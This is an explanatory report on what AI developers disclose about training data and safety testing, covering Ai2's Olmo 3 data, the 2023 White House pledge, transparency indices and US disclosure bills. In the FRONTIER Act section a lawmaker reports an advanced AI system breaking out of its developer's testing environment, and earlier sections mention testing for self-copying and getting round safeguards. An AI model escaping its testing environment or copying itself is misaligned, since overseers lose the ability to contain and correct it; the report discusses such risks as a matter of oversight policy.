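# What AI developers must share with governments and researchers, and what they may keep secret

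## What AI developers know, who asks for it and how it can be shared

AI developers, the companies and institutes that train artificial intelligence models, know things that outsiders cannot easily find out, such as what data a model was trained on, how it performed in safety tests and what went wrong after its release. Governments, researchers, authors and users all ask for parts of this information. Developers grant some requests and refuse others, often because they say disclosure would help competitors or create a danger. In July 2023 seven leading companies made a voluntary pledge to the White House that partly covered such sharing. California and the European Union have since made some disclosure compulsory.

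### How training works and what records it leaves

A language model consists mainly of weights, billions of numbers that determine how it turns the text it receives into the text it produces. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that the developer runs a very large body of examples through the model, and when the model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. Building a leading system from scratch this way costs hundreds of millions of dollars. People can't read the finished weights as they would a computer program, so those who want to know why a model behaves as it does usually ask about the training examples.

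Most developers describe those examples only in outline, but the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, publishes nearly everything about its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage of training for a family of models, the largest of which have 32 billion weights. The first stage, pretraining, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The second added 100 billion tokens that Ai2 had chosen to improve mathematics, coding and question answering, and the third used long documents. Post-training then turned the result into an assistant, using sample answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and problems whose solutions a computer can check.

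The earliest record is the raw collection. Ai2 began with 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages, containing 252.6 billion documents in total. Filters removed spam, adult sites, pages that were too short or too long and anything not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates cut that to 9.7 billion. The rules chosen for each step, such as a blocklist of web addresses, are also a record. Ai2 also gathered 238 million PDFs, mainly from academic sites, and screened them for personal details. A document with such details could stay only if its author would have meant it for the public, so a conference paper listing its authors' names and employers was acceptable, but a bank statement showing a person's name and employer was not.

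Ai2 then had to decide how much to take from each source, because it had 9.31 trillion tokens in its pool and wanted about 6 trillion. Its researchers trained many tiny models, each on a different mixture, tested them all, and used the scores to predict which mixture would work best for the large model. Web pages fell from 87% of the pool to 76% of the final mix. The volume of code tripled, so the model went through the average piece of code about three times, and the volume of mathematical web pages more than quadrupled.

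Developers also keep records that are common in other industries, including licences for material they do not own, bills for computing time, results of tests run before release and logs of incidents after it. They save copies of the weights from partway through training as well.

### Training data and safety information

Calls for openness from AI developers can refer to training data or to safety information. Training data is the text, images, code and other material a model learns from, including what the developer adds in post-training. Safety information covers test results, risk assessments, descriptions of safeguards and incident reports.

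Publishing training data may expose personal details, give copyright owners grounds to sue, and show competitors how a developer got its results. Publishing safety information rarely does much of this, but a detailed test report may explain how testers got round a safeguard, or which steps towards a biological weapon the model can help with. A reader could use that information before the developer has fixed the problem.

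Weights belong in neither group. Anyone who has them has the product, and Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer cannot recall them after release. Publishing weights also reveals little about the data used to train the model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable "open" releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires.

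AI developers disclose more about safety than about training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies against 100 indicators of openness. The companies tended to publish evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks, though often without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. Training data was among the subjects they disclosed least about. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. A revised list of indicators and newly added companies may explain some of the fall, but not all of it, because some companies stopped disclosing information they used to publish.

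### Who asks, and why

Governments mostly want safety information. They have to judge whether a new model could help someone attack a power grid or make a pathogen. Bengio and colleagues warn that governments may make the wrong rules if they act too early, but may leave the public unprotected if they wait for conclusive evidence. Developers hold much of that evidence and have commercial reasons not to share it.

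Researchers want both kinds, often to check a claim. For example, if a developer announces a high score on a mathematics test whose questions were in the training data, the score may reflect memory more than skill. This can happen by accident. When Ettinger and colleagues searched the material for their second training stage, they found entire test sets inside datasets that other groups had published. Removing them lowered the model's scores on some tests, including one of reading comprehension, but slightly raised its score on a well-known set of school mathematics problems. A leak therefore does not always inflate a score, and outsiders cannot tell whether it has without seeing the data. According to Wan and colleagues, no company in their index adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and test questions.

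Open data also lets researchers look for the causes of a model's behaviour. In September 2026 Ai2 described how Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, had used Olmo's post-training data to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and to try out targeted fixes. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* reports that the team looked for the origins of social reasoning and found that writing rich in dialogue had an outsized influence. Outside researchers could not have done either project with a closed model.

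Rightsholders, the owners of copyright and related rights, ask the narrower question of whether a model was trained on their work. Without an answer, it is hard for them to demand payment or go to court. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists helping copyright holders exercise their rights as one purpose of the training-data summary that EU law requires. In December 2025, OpenAI's copyright counsel told California legislators that they should not require developers to tell copyright holders whether their works are in a training set, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (2025).

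Users have a similar question about their personal data, and so far they have had little success getting an answer. Researchers at two Californian universities formally asked OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and others for access to their own data. None of the replies addressed the part of the request about training data, according to the NYU Engelberg Center's *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA*.

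Rivals can read whatever a developer publishes without asking for it. SwallowMath, for example, is a collection of mathematical web pages that a Meta model had rewritten. It raised test scores, but Ai2 wanted to avoid its licence terms. Its creators had published the instructions they gave the model, so Ai2 gave the same instructions to a different model and produced its own version. In a trial run, this version raised the score on one mathematics test by 18.5 points, against 16.0 for the original, though it was also larger. A companion dataset for code was harder to match. Ai2's remake gained 5.0 points where the original gained 10.3, and overtook it only when Ai2 used more than twice as much of the remake. So a method that fits in a few pages can be nearly as useful to a competitor as the data.

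### Five levels of sharing

A developer that agrees to share information can offer as little as a general statement. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, for example, covers all the company's systems in a few paragraphs. It states that the data runs to trillions of tokens and may include copyrighted material and personal information.

A public summary goes further and describes the data by category and source. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which the company wrote for the EU, names Common Crawl and OpenAI's own web crawler as sources and puts the text at more than 10 trillion tokens. It identifies the crawled websites only by type, such as legal and government resources or "region-specific portals".

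An itemised list names individual works or documents. California's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025), as introduced in February 2025, would let a copyright owner sue a developer for at least $1,000 per violation if the developer failed to provide the list of materials the bill requires.

Under supervised inspection, an outsider examines the material itself, typically on the developer's machines and under agreed rules, and leaves with findings but no copy. The last level is a full copy, which the recipient can keep and search at any time.

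The same ladder works for safety information. On the lowest rung, a developer states that it tested the model. On higher rungs, it shares a summary of the scores, then lists every test and result, then lets outside testers visit, and finally provides the complete record of what testers typed and what the model answered.

Who receives the information is a separate decision. A developer can post an itemised list on its website, or file the same list with a regulator that must keep it confidential. Confidential filing hides the list from competitors unless it leaks, but it also hides it from authors and academics, who have to trust the regulator to look for the things they care about. Some arrangements fall in between. To download an early version of Dolma, the dataset behind the Olmo models, people had to give their name, affiliation and intended use and accept a licence, according to Ai2's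 *Dolma* page. Approval was automatic, so the form recorded who had the data but did little to keep anyone out.

### One dataset at every level

Dolma 3, the pretraining data for Olmo 3, is a convenient example because all five levels are public. Ai2 released it with the models in late 2025, and the independent European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry records the data as released and documented. Ai2 has published newer open models since, including the small research models in its *Introducing Olmicro* (November 2026), but Olmo 3 is larger and its data report is very detailed. Olmo 3 is still modest by industry standards, and Ettinger and colleagues put the computing cost of the 32-billion-weight version at about $2.75 million. Ai2 also has less to lose from sharing than a company that depends on selling access to its models, because grants pay for part of its work, including $152 million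 from the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker NVIDIA that Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) describes.

The table shows what three readers would learn if Ai2 had stopped at each level.

| Level | What Ai2 would share | A regulator learns | An author learns | A competitor learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General statement | "Trillions of tokens of web pages, academic papers and code" | The broad kinds of source | Nothing about any particular work | Almost nothing |
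| Public summary | Six sources, with the size and share of each | Which sources deserve a closer look | That anything on the open web might be in it | How heavily Ai2 favours code and mathematics |
| Itemised list | 3.87 billion entries | Which sites and documents Ai2 used | Whether a known web address is in it | Where to collect the same material |
| Supervised inspection | Searches of the text on Ai2's machines | Whether the filters worked as Ai2 describes | Whether a given passage is in it, if someone searches on the author's behalf | Nothing, barring a leak |
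| Full copy | The text itself | The same, without relying on Ai2's tools | The same, without asking permission | A dataset ready for use |

How much a public summary reveals depends on how exact it is. Ai2 gives figures for Olmo 3's data to three significant digits, from 4.51 trillion tokens of web pages, 805 billion from academic PDFs and 409 billion of code down to 2.51 billion from Wikipedia and Wikibooks. The EU form that OpenAI filled in requires only a range, which for Olmo 3 would be 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. That range would not let a competitor work out the share of code or a regulator tell Olmo 3 from a model with a hundredth of the data.

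An itemised list may not answer an author's question, because its entries are hard to match to works. Where Ai2 found several near-identical copies of a web page, it kept the one with the latest collection date. An essay that first appeared on its author's own site and later on three others may therefore be listed under an address the author has never seen. Searching the text for a sentence from the essay would find it wherever it came from, but that requires inspection or a full copy of the data. The list's size is a smaller problem. At a hundred characters an entry, 3.87 billion entries would take up almost 400 gigabytes, which a computer can search without trouble.

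Even the full copy has gaps. The download in Ai2's *Dolma 3 Pool*, which is the data before mixing, contains the web pages and PDFs, and its licence permits reuse with attribution. Users have to get the code, mathematics and encyclopedia text elsewhere. Ai2 publishes the training mixes separately, and Ettinger and colleagues call these "reconstructions" of what the training runs sampled.

Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that knowing what is in a dataset gives little insight into why the developer put it there, and so gives people little to contest. A list of web pages does not show which pages the developer rejected, or why. For Olmo 3, many of the reasons are public too, but they are in the written report. For the second training stage, Ettinger and colleagues considered 25 sources of mathematical text, ran 80 trials and chose five of the sources.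 A researcher who wants to know why the model is good at algebra would start with that account, and a competitor could use it to skip most of the trials.

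## What the 2023 White House pledge promised to share

On 21 July 2023, seven American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on the safety of their AI models. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised nothing about training data. They also stopped short of promising to hand safety data to governments and academics, although some press coverage suggested they would.

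### The promises about sharing

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* contains the full text of the pledge. The companies agreed to (1) test their models for dangers, (2) work toward sharing information about risks, (3) protect unreleased model weights, (4) reward outsiders who report flaws, (5) label AI-generated sound and images, (6) publish reports on new models, (7) research risks to society, and (8) build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change. Commitments 2, 3 and 6 matter most for what the companies share and keep secret.

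In Commitment 2, the companies agree to "work toward" sharing information with each other and with governments about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. The only definite step is to set up or join a forum that develops common safety standards. The forum "can facilitate" the exchange of information, but the companies do not promise that it will, and the text sets no date, format or minimum content. The companies also agree to engage closely with governments, civil society and academia "as appropriate", which they judge for themselves. A company could arguably keep this commitment by joining a standards group without sharing any test results.

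Commitment 6 is firmer. The companies "commit to publish reports" on every significant new model within the pledge's scope. Each report should cover the company's safety tests, the model's important limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Results on dangerous capabilities should be included only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". This exception is reasonable because some test details are dangerous to publish, but each company decides what is responsible and does not have to disclose that it has left something out. The commitment also sets no deadline for the reports. The pledge's preamble is stronger and describes a duty to test systems for risks and make "the results of those assessments public", with no exception.

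In Commitment 3, the companies promise to keep unreleased model weights secret by treating them as "core intellectual property", limiting access to employees who need it, and watching for insider theft as carefully as they do for their most valuable trade secrets. They can still publish safety reports, because a company can describe how a model behaved in tests without releasing its weights.

The pledge does not require companies to disclose their training data. The July text uses the word "training" once, in a promise to support the education and training of students and workers, and the word "data" once, for the information embedded in a watermark. The pledge therefore doesn't help authors find out whether a company copied their books, or help researchers check whether test questions leaked into the training data.

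The companies also "intend" the commitments to last only until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" come into force. The text does not specify whose regulations count, or what happens if a law covers only some of the issues. The White House called the pledge a first step towards binding obligations, and lawmakers have since proposed and passed several.

### Which models it covered

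The July commitments that mention particular models apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text names GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. The companies therefore did not have to report on any model already on the market.

The pledge is less clear about which later models counted. If "current" means July 2023, the threshold stayed at about the level of GPT-4, and almost any new flagship would exceed it a few years later. If it means the date of each release, only a model that took the overall lead would count, and a company that stayed slightly behind its best rival could keep releasing models without having to report on any of them. The list of named models favours the fixed date but doesn't rule out the other reading. The pledge also gives no way to measure whether one model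 is "overall" more powerful than another.

The second group of companies signed a revised text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, which covers only new models more powerful than the most advanced one the same company has produced. This brought in companies such as Cohere, which might never have overtaken the industry's leaders but would presumably keep improving their own models. Both versions exclude a cheaper model that is weaker than its maker's flagship, however many people use it.

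The September text also added a condition that sharing through a forum must be "consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations". A company could therefore cite a confidentiality agreement with a customer or supplier as a reason to withhold information.

### How the press described it

The Washington Post's *Top Tech Firms Sign White House Pledge To Mitigate AI Risks* (2023) reported that the companies' promises included "sharing data about the safety of their systems with the government and academics". The pledge was weaker than this wording suggests. Under commitment 2, the companies agreed only to work toward sharing information among companies and governments, and to engage with academics as appropriate. They did not agree to deliver test results to officials or university researchers. A company could also satisfy commitment 6 with a written summary, although "data"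 suggests raw results.

The newspaper's sentence is still defensible as a short account of the whole pledge, because the public reports promised in commitment 6 give officials and academics some safety information. But the sentence combines a fairly firm promise to publish with a weak promise to share privately, and so sounds stronger than either.

The Associated Press was closer to the pledge's text. O'Brien and Miller (2023), in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, wrote that the companies would publicly report flaws and risks, and noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

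Academics made similar criticisms in Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech's voluntary AI safety commitments*. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, suggested that the wording was vague because the companies would not have agreed to more exact terms. Brandie Nonnecke of the University of California, Berkeley, said the companies wanted to help write the test they would be graded on. A White House official told The Washington Post that the commitments did not change the need for legislation.

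### Whether the companies kept it

The most thorough check so far is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the pledge, and scores all 16 signatories using only evidence the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76%). The whole team settled the rest and blamed much of the disagreement on the pledge's ambiguous wording.

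The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only months earlier, scored lowest at 13%. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Both groups had at least 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the pledge better suited the first group's existing practices.

Four indicators cover the promise to share information:

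| Indicator | Companies with public evidence | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Joined a forum or similar body | 16 of 16 | 100% |
| Shared information with other companies | 9 of 16 | 56.3% |
| Joined a forum that shares information about risks | 7 of 16 | 43.8% |
| Shared information with governments | 2 of 16 | 12.5% |

All 16 companies met the easiest of these criteria because they belonged to a consortium that the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, had set up. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that members gave the government non-public information through the consortium, so they did not count membership as sharing with governments. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing with governments, because they had agreements that let the institute test their models. Seven companies earned the point for belonging to a forum that shares risk information, most of them through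 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association.

Meta believed that it had kept commitment 2, on information sharing, by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues counted this as public reporting but not as sharing, because they required sharing to include something that wasn't already public. The pledge has no such rule, so Meta's reading is possible, but it would make commitment 2 largely repeat commitment 6, on public reporting.

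The 12.5% figure is best read as the share of companies whose cooperation outsiders can confirm. The other 14 companies may also have told governments something. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may share information privately, without leaving a public trace, and may not be free to disclose what it shared. Apart from commitment 6, the companies never promised to publish proof of what they did.

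This excuse does not apply to the public reports, which anyone should be able to find. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps market the models, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) earned the point for reporting safety evaluations. Some of the others may be excused because the pledge covers only models more powerful than the 2023 frontier, while Wang and colleagues scored every company's flagship model.

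The overall average is somewhat inflated because companies that make no audio or image models received full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images. The average for that commitment was 92%. The study has no scores from before July 2023, so it cannot show how much the companies would have done without the pledge. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges require each company to publish an account of what it has done, for example after six months.

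### What developers chose to disclose about training data

The pledge did not cover training data, so developers could decide how much to disclose about it. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose 2025 edition Wan and colleagues produced, tracks what they disclose. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which others can build products. The Index has 100 indicators, each worth one point.

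Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues published the first edition of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* in October 2023, three months after the pledge. They scored ten developers on the public documents they could find, and let the developers contest the results. The average score was 37 out of 100, and the highest, Meta's, was 54. The average on the data indicators was 20%, with Anthropic, Amazon, AI21 Labs and Inflection scoring zero on them. No developer earned a point for disclosing the copyright or licence status of its data. OpenAI had said in its GPT-4 technical report that it would give no details of how it had built the dataset.

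For the second edition, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) kept the same indicators but asked developers to submit their own reports. Fourteen did, and the average score rose to 58. Much of the rise came from the new procedure, because each developer disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to the average score. Outsiders benefited because the reports are public, but the developers could have published the same information earlier.

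The average data score rose from 20% to 34%. Among the eight developers in both editions, nearly all the improvement came from AI21 Labs and the group behind StarCoder, a code-writing model built by Hugging Face, ServiceNow and the open collaboration BigCode. The data scores of Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI did not change.

The average score for access to the data itself fell from 20% to 7%. StarCoder's developers earned both of the available points, and none of the other 13 developers earned any. One of those 13, the German company Aleph Alpha, said that German copyright law required it to delete training data after use.

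Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced the third edition on 9 December 2025. The table compares the three.

| Edition | Developers | Where the information came from | Average score | Averages for training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public documents | 37 | Data 20%, access to data 20% |
| May 2024 | 14 | Developers' own reports | 58 | Data 34%, access to data 7% |
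| December 2025 | 13 | Seven developers' reports and six that the researchers compiled | 40.7 | How developers acquired data 31%, properties of the data 15% |

The last row is hard to compare with the others. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, changed 36 and kept nine, making several stricter. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted also agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. This matters because companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those whose reports the researchers had to compile. Less open companies may also be less willing to write a report, so who wrote it may not explain the whole gap.

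Comparing only the nine companies that appear in both of the last two editions removes one of these problems. Seven of them scored lower in 2025, including Meta, which fell from 60 to 31, Mistral, from 55 to 18, and OpenAI, from 49 to 35. IBM rose from 64 to 95, and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, rose from 56 to 72. Some changes in what companies disclose are clear even without the scores. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had trained its flagship model on 1.2 trillion tokens, but in 2025 it gave no figure for its newer flagship.

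Six of the 13 companies in the 2025 edition had signed the White House pledge. IBM earned every available point on training data and was the only one to name the sources of its licensed data. Meta disclosed the size of its dataset but not the mix of languages or subjects in it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI earned no points for disclosing the properties of their data.

OpenAI and Anthropic were much more open about safety than about how they acquired data. Both scored 60% on risks and 80% on safeguards, but on acquiring data OpenAI scored 8% and Anthropic 25%. Google and Meta scored only 20% on risks and 33% on acquiring data. One indicator is close to what the companies promised in commitment 6. To meet it, a developer must have tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI met it, but Amazon, Google and Meta did not. Because the pledge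 sets no deadline, a later report might still have satisfied it.

Anthropic justified withholding information on 27 indicators with a single sentence about competitive advantage and intellectual property. Google argued that details of its training data could help people poison it by planting harmful material where the company would collect it. Wan and colleagues add that copyright lawsuits discourage openness about data. But IBM works under the same laws and disclosed everything the Index asked about. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses, including IBM, earned around five times as many points as the rest for disclosing what went into their models. Business customers have reason to care because they take on some of the risk when they build a product on someone else's model. Some developers told Bommasani and colleagues in 2024 that they took part because customers were asking.

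Evidence from 2026 shows little improvement. *MÖVE* (2026), a German project that assesses models for use in public administration, found that only seven of 39 models came with full documentation of how the developer had selected and prepared the data. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) applied 24 of the 2025 Index's indicators to 41 releases from 17 model families. All had downloadable weights, so the results do not cover closed models such as GPT-6. The 27 releases that offered little beyond weights averaged 5.2 points out of 24. The 14 that also came with training code and data, or enough information to reproduce them, averaged 16.1, partly because the indicators give points for those disclosures.

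Islam and Zaman compared each release with the one before it in the same family and found that the score fell in 11 cases, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. A lower score means that the newer model's documents omit something the older ones contained and do not state that the old description still applies. It does not mean that the developer withdrew anything. The scores of the Chinese company DeepSeek fell from 6 to 3 over six releases. Meta's report on the first Llama model, from early 2023, named the sources of its training data and gave the proportion of each. Its reports on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 described the data only in broader terms, although the Llama 3.1 report explained in more detail how Meta had processed it.

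## Proposals for mandatory disclosure compared with the pledge

The White House pledge let AI companies decide most of what they would disclose. Since June 2023, the European Parliament, President Joe Biden and several members of the US Congress have tried to set disclosure requirements by law instead. Any such requirement can be defined by six things: what the developer must share, with whom, in how much detail, who checks it, what happens if the developer doesn't comply, and what the developer may withhold.

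The pledge covers only safety information and is weak on most of these questions. Each company decides how much to publish and what to leave out. Even a demanding duty to disclose achieves little if developers can black out what they like and no official sees the original.

### Proposals from 2023 and 2024

On 14 June 2023, five weeks before the pledge, the European Parliament adopted its negotiating position on the EU's AI Act. It would have required companies offering foundation models for generative AI to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their use of copyrighted training data, or risk a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover. This would have been hard to do, because copyright protects almost any original text without registration, and a developer with billions of web pages cannot easily tell which are protected. The final law avoids this problem by requiring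 a summary of all training content.

In the United States, Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 is the only federal measure in this section that ever took effect. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. Companies that were training a sufficiently large model, or planned to, had to report three things to the Commerce Department:

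- their training activities, and how they protected these from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they secured them
- the results of red-team (adversarial) tests, and what the company had done about them.

Until the government issued its own guidance on testing, the company had to report any red-team results on certain dangers, including the model's ability to help with biological weapons, discover software flaws or copy itself.

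The order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each training token. The largest Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion weights and up to 5.9 trillion tokens, therefore took about 10^24 operations, or roughly 1% of the main threshold. The order therefore left out Ai2 and most other developers.

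The Commerce Department began demanding reports in January 2024, and in September it published a draft rule to make them routine. The rule would have required companies to report each quarter on any qualifying training run under way or planned for the next six months, and to answer follow-up questions within 30 days. The department expected no more than 15 companies to qualify. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the rule was final.

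This duty gave the government much more power than the pledge did. Officials no longer had to wait for companies to volunteer test results, and wilful refusal could bring a $10,000 fine or a year in prison. But researchers and authors gained nothing, because the Defense Production Act generally bars officials from publishing confidential information collected under it. The order also treated training mainly as an activity to monitor and protect, and did not make companies list their training data.

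Three bills in Congress focused on data. Representatives Don Beyer and Anna Eshoo introduced one of them, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, in December 2023. Under the bill, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, would have written rules on what developers must publish about their models and what they must file only with the agency. The sponsors wanted the FTC to consider what information copyright owners need to enforce their rights.

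Representative Adam Schiff's Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act of April 2024 had a narrower purpose. At least 30 days before releasing a model, a developer would have sent the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office, a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the copyrighted works in its training data. The Register would have put these notices in a public database. The bill had no exception for trade secrets, but it left unclear whether a summary had to name individual works. It set no maximum penalty, and the minimum of $5,000 would hardly deter a large developer.

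The TRAIN Act, which Senator Peter Welch introduced in November 2024 and again in July 2025, would instead let rightsholders request information. Someone who believes in good faith that a developer trained on their work could ask a federal court's clerk for a subpoena ordering the developer to hand over copies of the material or records that identify the works. The rightsholder would have to keep these confidential, so the public would learn nothing from them. If the developer refused, a court would presume that it had copied the work unless the developer could prove otherwise. That is more useful to an author than a small fine, because it helps the author win a copyright case. But authors would first need some reason to suspect copying.

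Congress passed none of these bills.

### The 2026 transparency bill

On 26 March 2026 Beyer introduced a new version of his bill with Mike Lawler, a Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a Democrat. The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require developers to publish a summary of where their training data came from and how they collected it, with a "broad description" of its size and composition. They would also have to disclose the computing power used in training, the model's known limitations, and its performance on standard tests, including how it handles risky questions on twelve subjects, from biological weapons to housing decisions. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) justifies the bill partly by the harm models can do in areas such as health care, lending and law enforcement.

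The bill applies to a developer whose model has more than 10 million monthly users, has more than 10 million monthly downloads, was trained with more than 10^26 operations, or performs strongly at tasks that could pose a significant risk to security, civil rights or public health. Fully open-source models are exempt. The 2023 version set the user threshold at 30,000 a month. The new version no longer mentions copyright, although the published summary might still help an author decide whether to sue.

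Beyer told Bloomberg Government that the sponsors did not want companies "giving away their secret sauce" (*AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*, 2026). But the bill has no exception for trade secrets. A developer may redact a document only to protect security or public safety, or to comply with federal law, and must briefly justify each redaction. The federal-law ground does not obviously cover trade secrets, because federal trade-secret law does not stop companies from disclosing their own. The FTC could still give trade secrets some protection when it writes the rules, since the bill lets it keep "sensitive" filings off its website and does not define "sensitive". Disclosure is also less risky because the descriptions are broad, and a competitor would learn little from a rough account of how much web text and code a developer used.

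The bill lets developers make the same redactions in documents they submit to the FTC as in those they publish, which weakens it as a check on them. A developer could cite security to withhold a passage from the regulator, and the bill has no special procedure for an official to see the unredacted text.

Industry's reaction was mixed. The trade group TechNet told Bloomberg Government that it supported federal transparency rules, and companies have asked for one national standard instead of several state ones. Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank, thought the bill would mainly create new grounds for lawsuits. Developers who trained on copyrighted work without permission do face that risk, but the possibility of suing is also a reason for copyright owners to want the information.

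### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, concentrated on safety. On 4 June 2026 they published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act and invited comments before its formal introduction (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

The draft would have required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework describing how they assess and manage severe risks. Every frontier developer above a revenue threshold would have had to publish a report with each new model and tell the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation about serious safety incidents within 15 days. The largest developers would also have had to hire a licensed auditor to examine them every six months. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier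 AI Goes Federal* (2026), most of the disclosure duties closely follow recent safety laws in California, New York and Illinois.

Obernolte and Trahan turned this part of the draft into a separate bill, which they introduced on 23 July with two other Republicans and two other Democrats. Erin Houchin, one of the Republicans, said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The new bill would require developers to report a loss of control over a model within 72 hours of learning enough to believe it had happened.

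The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) puts developers into three tiers. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and disclose serious incidents to the Commerce Department. A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it follows that framework. The top tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. These companies must also have a licensed auditor judge at least every six months whether their safeguards are adequate, since a company could fully follow its framework and still have poor safeguards.

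The report on a new model covers eleven subjects, including its release date, its intended uses, and its risk assessments and their results, but it does not cover training data. The bill would therefore give researchers and regulators more safety information but would not show authors which books a developer had used.

### Trade secrets in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish. They may also remove details of their safeguards and cybersecurity, anything that could endanger public safety or national security, and anything that other laws forbid them to disclose. The bill does not define "trade secret", so the definition would come from general law.

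Suppose a developer has tested whether its model can help someone make a pathogen. It could black out the test questions in its public report, but it would have to describe the kind of material it removed and explain why. It would also have to keep the missing text for at least five years and send a complete copy to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official who would run the scheme. The pledge requires none of these steps when a company omits a dangerous result.

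The rules are stricter for the reports that licensed auditors write about the largest companies. Redactions in these reports must be "reasonably necessary", and the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general can ask the Under Secretary to review them. The Under Secretary has 30 days to decide and may read the full report in private. Researchers, journalists and rightsholders cannot request a review. The bill has no similar procedure for the developers' own reports, although the Under Secretary could write rules on how companies must justify their redactions.

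The drafting is less clear for the annual audits of large developers. One clause requires the company to give the Under Secretary a redacted copy of the audit report, and another requires a complete copy of any publication the company redacts. Congress would need to clarify the wording, because a regulator who sees only the redacted version cannot tell whether the company hid a trade secret or an embarrassing failure.

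The bill also exempts the licensed auditors' reports and supporting material from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), under which anyone can request federal records. Incident reports have no such blanket exemption, but the Under Secretary must limit access to them, and FOIA already protects trade secrets and confidential business information.

### Industry's objection to the audits

NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, supported parts of the Great American AI Act but objected to its audits. Its policy director, Patrick Hedger, said in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* that the "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements could endanger trade secrets and private records.

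Both the draft and the FRONTIER Act entitle auditors to unredacted material, and the FRONTIER Act adds access to the staff, systems and records they reasonably need. An auditor might work for several competing developers, or one of its employees might later join one of those developers. Even an honest auditor could then find it hard to forget a rival's training method.

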